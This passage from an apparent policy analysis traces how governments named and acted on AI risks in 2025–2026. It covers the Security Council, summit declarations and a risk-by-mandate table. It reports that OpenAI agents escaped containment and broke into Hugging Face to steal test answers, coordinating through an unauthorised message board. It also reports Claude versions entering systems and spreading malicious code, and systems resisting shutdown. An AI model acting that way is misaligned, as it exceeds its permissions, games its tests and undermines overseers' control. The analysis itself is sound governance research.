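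The Council as a whole agreed on little. At the end of 2025, four of its fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and international security, which the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes. AI also came up in the Council's counter-terrorism work, which already had committees and staff. On 11 September 2026, members were due to adopt their first formal statement on terrorism in five years. Talks had reportedly been tense over "new tech language" and which groups to name, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

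*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) calls the meeting of 23 September 2026 the Security Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, including the possible loss of human control. France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI attended in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, spoke by video link.

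Barrot later explained why he had called the meeting in an essay for *Le Grand Continent*, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got round the barriers meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they had been set. In a second group of incidents, versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to distribute malicious code under false identities. The UN's scientific panel added that the OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

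These were failures of control, with no hostile state or terrorist behind them. Yet France's argument for the Council's jurisdiction was about misuse. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France said AI makes dual-use expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

The choice of argument made legal sense because the Council had dealt with dangerous knowledge before. In resolution 1540 of 2004, it ordered every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A model that teaches someone to make a nerve agent fits that pattern easily, but a model that leaves its test environment does not, because the Council was built to respond to identifiable actors. So although loss of control prompted the meeting, a decision based on the French argument might not have covered it.

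The American and Chinese answers were nearly opposite. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Twenty-one months earlier, an American secretary of state had chaired a Council meeting on AI and called the technology a possible threat to peace.

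Fu Cong asked for more global governance, with the UN as its main channel. He objected to exclusive "small circles" of states that force others to choose sides. At another debate on 24 November, he urged governments to "avoid overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He did not name a country, but his likely target was American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which Washington justifies on national security grounds. Zeng and colleagues complain about export controls in similar terms.

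France asked for a global rule on security grounds. The United States accepts security as a reason for its own policy but rejects the global rule. China wants global rules but distrusts the security grounds. According to 谭, Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must control AI, but said that each state should decide on the controls for itself and that any talks should proceed by consensus among governments. A state could support "control" in this sense without taking any international action.

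### The earlier quarrel over "information security"

Diplomats have had a similar argument about computer networks. In 1998 Russia proposed a General Assembly resolution on information technology and international security, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. The Assembly asked governments for their views on several topics, including the "definition of basic notions related to information security".

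Russia and the United States never agreed on a definition of "information security", and each side preferred a term that implied the remedy it wanted. For Russia, and later China, "information security" covers content as well as computer systems, so foreign news or online organising that unsettles a government can count as a threat. The United States and its allies preferred "cybersecurity", which is about protecting networks and data from intrusion. They suspected that a treaty on information security would give censorship a legal basis, while Russia suspected that without a treaty the United States would keep its lead in offensive hacking.

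The drafters eventually got round the problem with a duller term. UN texts now mostly refer to the security of "information and communications technologies", or ICTs, which neither side had to treat as a defeat. The institutions came slowly:

- The first expert group, in 2004 and 2005, could not agree on a report.
- Later groups reported by consensus in 2010, 2013 and 2015. In 2013 they agreed that international law applies to states' use of these technologies, and in 2015 they proposed 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime.
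- In 2018 the Assembly set up two bodies on the same subject, one proposed by Russia and one by the United States.
- In July 2025 governments agreed on a single permanent mechanism, 27 years after the first resolution.

The dispute over terms delayed a common forum and at one point led to two forums, but states still agreed on norms. Those norms remained voluntary, and states have kept hacking each other. The vocabulary does not fully explain this, because Russia and the United States disagreed about censorship and military advantage and would have done so whatever terms they used. The terms had more effect on the agenda. As long as Russia's term covered content, Western delegates had a reason to resist talks that might otherwise have dealt with attacks on hospitals or power grids.

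AI has started in a somewhat better position than cyber did, because nobody disputes that the Hugging Face break-in was bad. Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The cyber precedent suggests that governments should start with a narrow term like this and leave the broader, contested terms for later, but also that agreeing on the definition could take years. A government that regards hostile content as an attack may want AI-written propaganda to count as an incident.

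### Authority, secrecy and rivalry

The case for treating frontier AI as a security matter rests mainly on the Security Council's power to issue binding orders, since declarations are only requests. Resolution 1540 shows how that power might be applied to dangerous knowledge. The Council created a committee to follow up the resolution, and states report to it on their laws. A similar resolution could oblige governments to stop companies from releasing models that give substantial help with biological weapons. Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to develop such weapons as a narrow agreement that every country could support. A security meeting also attracts more attention, and the heads of two rival AI companies would be unlikely to answer a summons from the working group on data governance.

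The authority is mostly theoretical, though. Using it takes nine votes and no veto, and an American representative had just told the Council that there should be no new structure. *Aware but Unwired* finds that the Council lacks regular access to technical experts, struggles to attribute responsibility for harm that AI causes, and has not worked out when AI counts as a threat to the peace. It also argues that the Council's permanent members are likely to resist rules on military AI because they are among the states building it. It recommends starting with existing tools, such as regular briefings and the experts who monitor sanctions. At an informal session on 2 September 2026, members discussed a less contentious topic, how AI could help prevent conflicts.

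The objection from securitisation theory concerns the effects of getting AI accepted as a security matter. In the framework that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use to distinguish threat language from risk language, threat language justifies secrecy and unconstrained action. They also distinguish national securitisation, where a country is in danger, from "macrosecuritisation", where humanity as a whole is. The two can coexist, but competition between states can undermine the coordination that a danger to everyone requires. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments would do better to manage AI through ordinary risk-based policy.

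Their counts cannot show that threat talk produces secrecy, but the events of 2026 give the worry some support. President Trump's June order assigned the testing of models' hacking abilities to agencies that keep the results classified. Borenstein and Peltz report that, the day before the Council met, he ruled out accepting controls on AI while his country competes with China for the lead. The European exemptions also support the worry. The AI Act no longer applies to a use of AI once a government reclassifies it as national security, which gives ministries a reason to use the label generously. Describing AI as a security matter can therefore bring it before the Council and also exempt it from regulation at home.

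The Council meeting was public, however, and the executives gave their warnings in front of the press. In this case, treating AI as a security matter led to more openness than there is in the companies' ordinary dealings with governments. Secrecy seems to come from handing the subject to intelligence and defence agencies, which a government can do without involving the UN.

Delangue, whose company had been the victim, argued against a closed response. He wanted developers to be required to share complete "agent traces", the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, so that others could learn from an attack. He also warned that science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions. At the same meeting, Barrot compared AI with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and with the atom.

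That week's most concrete result on incident reporting came from outside the Council. The Center on International Cooperation counts a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among the week's developments, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken beforehand of a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. The deal supports the case for a security frame better than anything the Council did, since the two governments that disagree most about global rules could both accept it. But nothing Bessent described would oblige either government to warn Australia that someone's AI agent was inside its health database.

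## Did the risks that were named get mandates, and which were left out?

The American–Chinese deal on AI incidents came about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Few other risks have led to an agreement that quickly. Governments have been naming bias and job losses in international texts since 2019, but by December 2026 most of the duties meant to address them had not taken effect, pending a start date or ratification.

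### How the table counts

The table below counts a risk as named from the year when governments first presented it as something that can go wrong in a heading, principle or stated priority of a main international text on AI. Passing mentions do not count, so bias dates from the OECD principles of 2019, although G7 leaders had mentioned it the year before. Hoped-for benefits do not count either. OECD governments mentioned "protecting natural environments" in 2019, but as a good thing that AI might do. Environmental damage therefore dates from 2021, when UNESCO's members included the damage from AI itself in their chapter on the environment.

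What followed can be a national or international body or legal duty, as long as its task covers the risk as it arises with AI. The test in the last column is stricter than the definition of a mandate used so far. To meet it, someone must have set money aside for the task or gained the power to make those causing the harm change what they do. Staff time borrowed from other work does not count. Military use needs an exception because governments put autonomous weapons on a treaty agenda before they wrote any text on AI.

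| Risk | First prominent naming | Body or duty that followed | Delay | Money or powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | OECD principles, 2019 | Data protection authorities, under laws such as the GDPR | None; they already existed | Both |
| Bias | OECD principles, 2019 | EU duty to look for bias in high-risk systems and correct it | 5 years to the law, over 8 until it applies | Powers, from December 2027 |
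| Cyber misuse | Hiroshima code, 2023 | British institute's tests; EU rules for the most capable models | None for the tests, under 2 years for the rules | Both |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Hiroshima code, 2023 | The same, plus a British biosecurity laboratory | The same | Both |
| Loss of control | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | The same institute and EU rules, plus a fund for alignment research | The same | Both |
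| Military use | Talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 | Group of government experts, 2017 | 3 years | Neither |
| Energy and environment | UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | EU duty to record a model's energy use, 2024; energy observatory, 2025 | About 3 years | Neither; figures only |
| Jobs | OECD principles, 2019 | Network of observatories, 2025; treaty on platform work, 2026 | Nearly 6 years | Neither, until states ratify the treaty |
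| Market concentration | Paris summit statement, 2025 | None | 22 months so far | Only general competition law |
| Harm to children | Council of Europe convention, 2024 | EU ban on exploiting a person's age, 2024; British team on abuse images, 2025 | None | Both, in Europe |

Six of the ten named risks got a mandate and some means of carrying it out: privacy, bias, the two kinds of misuse, loss of control and harm to children. Military use, energy, jobs and market concentration got, at most, somebody to study or discuss them. The table covers only risks that governments named, so the others are discussed later.

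The delays are not strictly comparable. A minister can open a testing office in a few weeks, whereas a duty on companies requires legislation and then technical standards. The British taskforce had its £100 million six months before countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, so "none" in those rows does not mean that naming the risks led quickly to action.

The row on loss of control does contain wording that was later used in law. EU lawmakers were finishing the AI Act in the weeks after Bletchley, and they put the declaration's words on control and alignment into recital 110, which explains the systemic risks of general-purpose models. The code of practice for those models now lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess. Lawmakers had decided to regulate such models before the summit, so Bletchley did not create the duty, but it probably helped settle which risks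 the duty covers.

A second pattern is harder to attribute to wording. Most of the risks that officials were given the means to address can show up in a single product. An evaluator can ask one model for help with a pathogen, or check whether one hiring tool marks women down. Examining a model can't reveal unemployment or a monopoly, because those harms come from what thousands of firms do at once. Officials already knew how to inspect products, and they were more often given the means to address risks that inspection could find.

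### Energy

In Paris in February 2025, the signatories welcomed "an observatory on the energy impact of AI with the International Energy Agency". The agency (IEA), which collects energy statistics and advises mostly wealthy governments, launched the observatory within four months. According to the IEA (2025), the Energy and AI Observatory shows how much electricity data centres use in each region and presents 20 case studies of AI in the energy business, such as schools in Stockholm that use it to cut their heating.

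The Paris wording deserves only a little of the credit for the IEA's data, which the agency would very likely have published without a summit. According to its plan of activities for 2025 and 2026, the IEA began a major programme on AI and energy in 2024 and held a conference on the subject that December. Its first projections of data centres' electricity use date from 2017.

The observatory's scope does match the word used in the statement, "energy". A commentary on the website of eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on electronic commerce, pointed out that the final text had dropped climate and narrowed the environment to energy. It attributed this to the influence of France, which has a large nuclear industry. The IEA's plan covers energy supply for data centres, the use of AI to run power systems and speed up energy research, and dialogue with companies. It does not mention the water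 that data centres use. But the IEA, as an energy agency, would have written much the same plan if the signatories had written "environment".

The agency's figures are useful. In April 2025 it projected that electricity demand from data centres built for AI would more than quadruple by 2030, which requires growth of about 26 per cent a year from 2024. *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that demand from AI-focused centres grew by 50 per cent in 2025, against 17 per cent for all data centres and 3 per cent for electricity use worldwide. One year of data does not establish a trend, but an observatory exists to give this kind of warning.

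Nobody has a mandate to act on AI's energy use. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much energy a model used, but sets no limit. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) mentions a coalition for sustainable AI that came out of the summit, but its members are leading companies in the sector.

Golpayegani and colleagues concluded that the environmental impact of AI is "underrepresented" across their 13 international texts, most of all in the recent EU ones. Their collection contains no summit declarations, so it omits the Paris statement. They also list sustainable development and climate among the notable topics in the texts from outside the EU. Both findings can be true, because a text can discuss at length how AI could help meet the development goals without mentioning its electricity use. They recommend impact assessments and efficiency standards, either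 of which would impose a duty that the present texts do not.

### Jobs

The Paris signatories also wanted a network of observatories on AI and work. The OECD and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, now run it as the Collaborative Network of AI Observatories on the Future of Work. Kumar (2026), in *AI@Work Labs*, describes it as a voluntary platform where publicly funded observatories, companies and non-profit groups share knowledge and try to align their methods.

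One of its members is a network of five laboratories, in France, Britain, Canada, Brazil and Poland, that study how AI changes particular workplaces. They had been working together since February 2024, a year before the summit. Britain did not sign the Paris statement, but the British laboratory takes part, and Kumar lists the AI Security Institute among its funders. The laboratories' first annual report is mainly a review of other people's research, a survey of the five members and a plan for what to study. The wider network had its first anniversary in February 2026, and ILO and OECD officials spoke about it at a conference that month, according to the programme posted by Arborus (2026), a French group for equality at work.

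In September 2026 a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly adopted a draft resolution inviting states to set up mechanisms to track AI's effect on wages, skills and job quality, which suggests its members did not think such monitoring was in place. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), the report behind the draft, shows why monitoring is needed. According to the OECD, the occupations at the highest risk of automation account for 27 per cent of employment in its member countries, yet employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. The draft contains 16 invitations on labour markets alone, but none would be binding on governments.

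The strongest duty came from a text about something else. On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention 193, on decent work in the platform economy, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) sets out what it requires of companies such as taxi and delivery apps:

- They must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work.
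- A worker who loses pay, or whose account the company suspends, can ask for a written explanation and a review that involves a person.
- They may not cut anyone off for discriminatory reasons.

The United States and New Zealand voted against the convention, and Britain abstained. States still have to ratify it before it binds them, and delegates ran out of time to finish the recommendation that would have explained how to apply it.

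The ILO put the subject on its agenda in 2023, two years before the Paris summit, because platform companies were treating their workers as self-employed. Because the drafters were not trying to govern AI, they produced a good rule with an odd limit. Under this treaty, a courier whose account an app closes automatically can demand a human review, but a warehouse employee whose ordinary employer uses the same software cannot. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* objects that the risks of automated management are not confined to one sector. The treaty also does not address job losses.

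Over 70 employers have gone further, signing a pledge in Paris to consult unions about AI and train their staff, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). The union federation had an interest in celebrating the pledge, and workers cannot enforce it.

### Market concentration

The Paris signatories' call to avoid market concentration is weaker than the "explicit and strong call" praised in the commentary on eTrade for all. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, it appears inside a priority about making innovation thrive, between "enabling conditions for its development" and "industrial recovery". The signatories then listed what they had done to deliver on their priorities, with items on public-interest AI, energy and jobs but none on concentration.

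UNESCO's members had been more specific in 2021, when they asked states to prevent the abuse of dominant positions in AI. This request was one paragraph in a long chapter on the economy, and it did not lead to a new body either.

The closest thing to a remedy is the foundation Current AI, which grew out of the public-interest item. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reports that it started with $400 million from the French government, other countries, companies and charitable funders, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* lists better access to local data sets, for example in health care, among the things Current AI's grants will fund. If enough people build good open alternatives, the largest companies will have less control over AI.

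In AI governance, $400 million is a lot of money, about 40 times the yearly budget of the American testing centre, but it is very little beside the market it might change. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (IEA, 2026) reports that five large technology companies made capital investments of more than $400 billion in 2025, a thousand times as much, and were set to spend 75 per cent more in 2026. The grants can still be useful, but a foundation with Google as a core partner is unlikely to campaign for breaking Google up, and it has no power to block a merger.

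National competition authorities have had that power since long before 2025. A looser coding rule would therefore count concentration, like privacy, as a risk that existing regulators already covered. But the GDPR contains rights about automated decisions, so data protection officials have a task that concerns AI directly, whereas the Paris signatories gave competition officials no new tasks.

A year later, the New Delhi declaration addressed access but no longer mentioned concentration. Widening access can increase concentration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes how American officials in New Delhi promoted a programme to help other countries build "sovereign" AI on American chips, cloud services and models. A country that accepts gets better access, and the companies behind those products get another customer that would find it hard to leave. The summit's vocabulary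 had no term for this second effect.

### Bias and harm to children

Of the risks that have a legal duty attached, bias has had the longest delay between being named and being regulated. The EU's postponed duty begins to apply to hiring software in December 2027, more than eight years after the OECD adopted its principle on fairness.

The delay may have been easier to overlook because one body after another wrote that AI should be fair, and each text looked like progress. Hardly any of these texts gave inspectors the right to examine a hiring tool. Ordinary discrimination law applied throughout, but a rejected applicant has to suspect the software before she can complain about it, and she usually can't see how it scored her. The EU's duty is meant to fill that gap.

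Bias is also the clearest case of a risk losing a mandate. Britain's institute used to have a mandate to work on it but no longer does. India's institute funds research on bias, but no international body is responsible for checking for it.

Governments named harm to children late but acted on parts of it at once. The Council of Europe convention of 2024 has an article on the rights of children and people with disabilities. The EU's AI Act of the same year bans systems that exploit a person's age to cause significant harm. Britain set up a team on child abuse images in 2025, and the EU banned apps that make intimate images without consent in 2026. Child abuse images were already a crime in many countries, so the police had a framework ready.

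For that reason, the mandates cover abuse images better than conversations with chatbots. A team that pursues abuse images has no reason to look at a 13-year-old who spends her evenings confiding in a chatbot. The EU's ban might apply to the company behind the chatbot if someone could show that it exploited her age and did her serious harm, which would be difficult. Delegates at the UN's first Global Dialogue agreed on protecting children but gave no body the task, although the scientific panel can report on it.

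### The seven initiatives from New Delhi

The full text of the New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), mentions seven initiatives:

- a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources
- a Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another
- a Trusted AI Commons, which collects technical tools, benchmarks and good practice
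- a network of scientific institutions that use AI
- a platform for exchanging experience on AI and social empowerment
- guiding principles on reskilling, with a playbook on workforce development
- guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI, with a playbook on infrastructure

The drafters described all seven Delhi initiatives as voluntary. Signatories "recognize" two of them and merely "take note" of the other five. They did not say who would host or pay for any of them, or when anybody would report. In Paris, by contrast, the signatories at least named the IEA, and the observatory opened that June. None of the Delhi initiatives is a mandate on the strict definition, and none has a deadline. At the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, governments could ask what the seven have produced.

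Two of them concern risks in the table. The reskilling principles address jobs, but they treat workers' skills as what needs to change. The signatories also recognised AI's growing demands on "energy, infrastructure, and natural resources", which is broader than the Paris wording, and offered efficiency as the answer. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports a separate promise by participating firms, including frontier developers, to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. This promise may prove more useful because the firms hold usage data that no labour ministry has, although they will also choose what to publish.

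The wording changed from "safe" to "secure" between the preparations and the final declaration. According to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, the working group on the subject, co-chaired by India, Brazil and Japan, was called "Safe and Trusted AI". The heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI".

The signatories did not mention bias, privacy, children or market concentration. The omission hardly matters for privacy, because data protection authorities continued their work. It matters more for risks that only the texts address. Market concentration had been a stated priority for a year, but it had no office, no budget and no official responsible for getting it back into the texts.

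### What nobody named

The table makes the process look better than it is, because all ten rows describe risks that made it into a text. Finding the omitted risks requires a list that diplomats did not write, such as the one the CSET team used to classify documents. The subjects on that list that the documents covered least included the welfare of AI systems, which no summit declaration from Bletchley to New Delhi mentions, and the interaction of many AI agents. The Hugging Face break-in brought interacting agents to governments' attention before they had written the subject into any of the main texts.

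A risk named in international texts can also be missing from national ones. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* examined 35 speeches and official statements from ten African states and the African Union, as well as the strategies of 13 countries and the Union. Its two researchers read each document in full and graded it. All 14 strategies scored "high" for emphasis on development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco scored high and six countries scored low.

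When African governments wrote about risks, they mostly covered disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They gave little attention to the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy, dependence on foreign technology and the dangers of frontier models. Kenya's strategy is a partial exception because it discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms. One proposed explanation is that the familiar risks have identifiable victims and fit existing laws, while the others are diffuse and hard to turn into policy. This explanation fits the pattern in the table fairly well.

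The researchers published before September 2026, when the leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control. By signing, both asked for mandatory testing of frontier models, though their national strategies contained little on the subject. Their signatures may commit them to more than their ministries have prepared for, or an international text may be how the subject first reaches those ministries.

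### Does naming one risk crowd out another?

Many critics of the Bletchley summit believed that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from harms people already suffer. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of present harms such as bias, or a benefit, then said how worried they were about various risks.

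Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the larger concern. The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from immediate harms therefore looks wrong for public opinion, at least over the length of a survey.

The experiments' results can't be assumed to hold in diplomacy. A survey respondent can be very worried about every risk at once, but a delegation has only a few officials and a fixed number of hours. When the ILO's negotiators ran out of time in June 2026, they lost a whole recommendation. The participants also saw headlines once, whereas officials hear the same frame for years from people they work with. The experiments covered two rich countries with frontier laboratories or large testing offices, so we can learn little from them about a ministry in Dakar that may send the same person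 to every meeting.

The summit texts offer a rough test of whether risks compete with each other for space. After catastrophic risk was dropped, everyday harms got more space in the 2025 Paris text but not in the New Delhi text, which focused on the benefits of AI instead. Any particular risk therefore seems more likely to be crowded out by optimism about AI as a whole than by another risk.

The African study also argues that the pursuit of development pushes safety aside, but its grades cannot show this because every strategy scored "high" on development. A focus on development therefore cannot explain why Morocco's strategy is strong on safety and Senegal's is weak.

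The argument that some risks crowd out others is stronger within a single office, because its researchers can only run so many tests. Britain's institute dropped bias when it took on crime. But the ministry excluded bias and freedom of speech in the same phrase, which looks more like an attempt to avoid a political dispute than a response to a staff shortage.

The real competition between risks is probably for meeting time. The Global Dialogue has only two days a year, so time spent on child protection leaves less for loss of control. The hours that delegates give to each subject when they meet in New York in May 2027 would be better evidence of whether some risks crowd out others than word counts from the summary.

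## Was it the words, or power and events?

Competition for meeting time may explain why one risk gets an hour and another gets none, but not why the risks that governments discuss keep changing. The wording of earlier texts is one possible cause. The others are the 2025 change of government in Washington, the interests of host countries and their AI companies, industry lobbying, and events that alarmed people. These did not all change at the same time, so dates help to separate their effects. The most useful date is November 2026, when a declaration had "safety" in its title, nine months after governments in New Delhi had left the word out altogether. The same US administration was in office throughout.

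### A new government in Washington

Kraus makes the fullest case for American influence. President Biden's officials had led much of the earlier cooperation, and Biden had discussed AI with Xi Jinping several times. President Trump distrusts international agreements in general. In his first term he left, or moved to leave, the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council. In 2025 he threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Leaders who wanted to avoid another quarrel with him had good reason to keep AI risks out of a shared text.

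The dispute was partly about the word "safety" itself. Some Republicans treated "AI safety" as a polite name for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz accused one nonprofit group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called Biden-era censorship. Trump's AI Action Plan recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's risk framework. Kraus concedes that safety texts, including the G7's Hiroshima code, sometimes do cover those subjects. His explanation is about power, but that power worked partly through how people understood the word "safety". The same administration kept testing whether models could help with biological weapons after it renamed the safety institute.

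If the change of government were the main cause, "safety" should have stayed out of international texts until the US position changed. It had not changed by September 2026, when Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he added.

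A narrower version of the explanation holds up better. American objections may determine which texts the United States signs, while other governments write what they want once they stop hoping for its signature. This fits the record of American signatures since 2025, but it does not explain why other governments gave up on that signature in the autumn of 2026 rather than in February.

### Hosts and their firms

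A summit's host decides whom to invite and has most of the say over the agenda. A month before the first Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) saw a weakness in this in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They credited the early summits' success partly to hosts with expertise in advanced AI, which later hosts might lack. They also warned that a wide agenda could entangle the summits in other disputes, such as those over social media. They proposed splitting the meetings into two tracks, one where leading AI countries and companies would work on the most capable systems under a multi-year plan, and another where the host could pursue its own subjects.

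If hosts choose the words, texts from the same host should be worded similarly, whatever their dates. France is a good test because it hosted in February 2025 and again in November 2026, under the same president. The word "risk" was far more frequent in the second text. So the host's identity does not explain the change, although a shift in its interests might.

French interests shifted in 2023. France had earlier proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but some 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for them and arguing for voluntary self-regulation instead. In between, as Kraus recounts, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, who had been Macron's digital minister and a founding member of his party, warned that the Act's compliance costs "could kill Mistral". The shift came a year before Trump's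 re-election, so the re-election cannot have caused it.

Mistral's interests also fit parts of the 2026 declaration, which the company signed. The declaration takes a soft line on stripping the safeguards from open models, in a sentence that also defends "the benefits of open-weight development", and Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. France's position had also become easier to combine with talk of safety. At the UN in September, Macron said that France intended to compete in frontier AI and that governments must be able to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". Most of those actors are American, so France would lose little from closer inspection of them.

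Still, Mistral had much the same interests in February 2025, when the Paris text barely mentioned risk. Those interests explain which promises France kept weak better than why it took up the subject.

The United States also acted as a host that autumn, and a week after the Paris meeting its officials signed a San Francisco Declaration with nine other governments: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's purpose as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Britain and Japan had also signed in Paris, and Australia, Singapore and the Emirates had joined September's Call for Control. Within two months, these five governments had accepted both that people need protection from AI and that AI needs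 protection from theft. The two ideas are compatible, but which one a text adopted seems to have depended on who drafted it.

### What the companies wanted

If lobbying shapes official wording, the wording should follow what the largest companies ask for, and very roughly it has. In May 2023 the head of OpenAI warned the US Congress of human extinction, and six months later governments at Bletchley wrote of catastrophic harm. By mid-2025 OpenAI was earning over $10 billion a year. Kraus thinks the industry's growing profits and visible benefits helped its lobbyists turn the discussion away from risk.

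In 2026 the industry split over whether to slow AI development. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that leading figures, including executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed. According to the Center on International Cooperation, calls for a slowdown were already growing before the Security Council met in September. Anthropic and OpenAI then signed the Paris declaration, but Meta did not.

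The companies' promises also seem written to protect their current practices. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluators, but only as "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that admits few evaluators today can argue that it already complies. In September, Trump had gathered several top executives to sign an agreement that was mainly about self-regulation.

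This explanation is hard to test because lobbyists mostly work in private. Companies and governments may have moved together because companies lobbied, or because both were reacting to the same news.

### What happened between New Delhi and Paris

| 2026 | Event | Text or agreement |
|---|---|---|
| February | | New Delhi declaration, without "safety" or "risk" |
| Spring | Anthropic introduces a powerful new model, Mythos | In May, Trump and Xi agree to start talks on AI |
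| June and early July | | G7 meeting on AI; UN panel's first findings; Guterres puts safety first in Geneva |
| 9 to 22 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI discloses it | |
| 21 to 25 September | Australia discloses that an OpenAI agent got into a health statistics database | Call for Control; Security Council meeting; US–China agreement on incidents |
| November | | Paris declaration; San Francisco Declaration; Bridgetown Call |

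The July break-in is the obvious candidate for a shock. Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that OpenAI had disclosed the break-in in a blog post and called it "unprecedented". Governments had discussed a system escaping its operators as a possibility for years. Now a named company had said that one of its systems had escaped and damaged another company.

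Leaders clearly reacted to the July break-in, first in the Call for Control and again in Paris. The Paris promise on shutting models down covers "training and internal use", which closely fits the July events because the break-in began inside a company's own test. No earlier summit declaration had covered that stage so directly.

But the break-in cannot explain what people said before it happened. On 1 July, the UN's scientific panel reported on systems that resisted shutdown. A few days later in Geneva, Guterres put safety at the top of his priorities, and UN News was already writing about "catastrophic harm". The Australian case cannot have influenced most of the leaders who signed the Call for Control either, because Australia's prime minister disclosed it two days after the Call appeared. The prime minister, who had signed the Call, may have known about the database by then. The break-in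 probably sped up a change that had begun in the spring.

Someone who favours events as the explanation can fairly answer that Mythos was an event too. But AI companies release something alarming every few months, so almost any change in diplomatic language will have an event shortly before it. Events also push in different directions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that caused record losses in Nvidia's shares, and an influential Trump donor called it AI's "Sputnik moment". This shock came two weeks before the first Paris summit, and it made people want to go faster. ChatGPT had pushed in both directions in 2023, prompting a public letter calling for a pause as well as a "code red" at Google and a $10 billion investment by Microsoft.

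People can also describe the same event in different ways. Headlines said that the OpenAI agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), disagreed: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In his view the agent had cheated. If the agent rebelled, the remedy is a way to switch it off. If it cheated on a badly designed test, the remedy is better tests and stronger containment. If the attack on someone's servers matters most, the police and the cyber agencies should handle it. Governments used several of these descriptions within ten weeks. The Call for Control asked for mandatory testing, France told the Security Council about dual-use expertise, and Washington and Beijing settled on the term "incidents".

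### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The American–Chinese arrangement is the best case for power and events together, and its history began before July. American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel then disappeared with the change of government in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) finds it remarkable that the two countries then went more than two years without official talks, even as incidents increased. Incidents alone had therefore not been enough to restart the talks.

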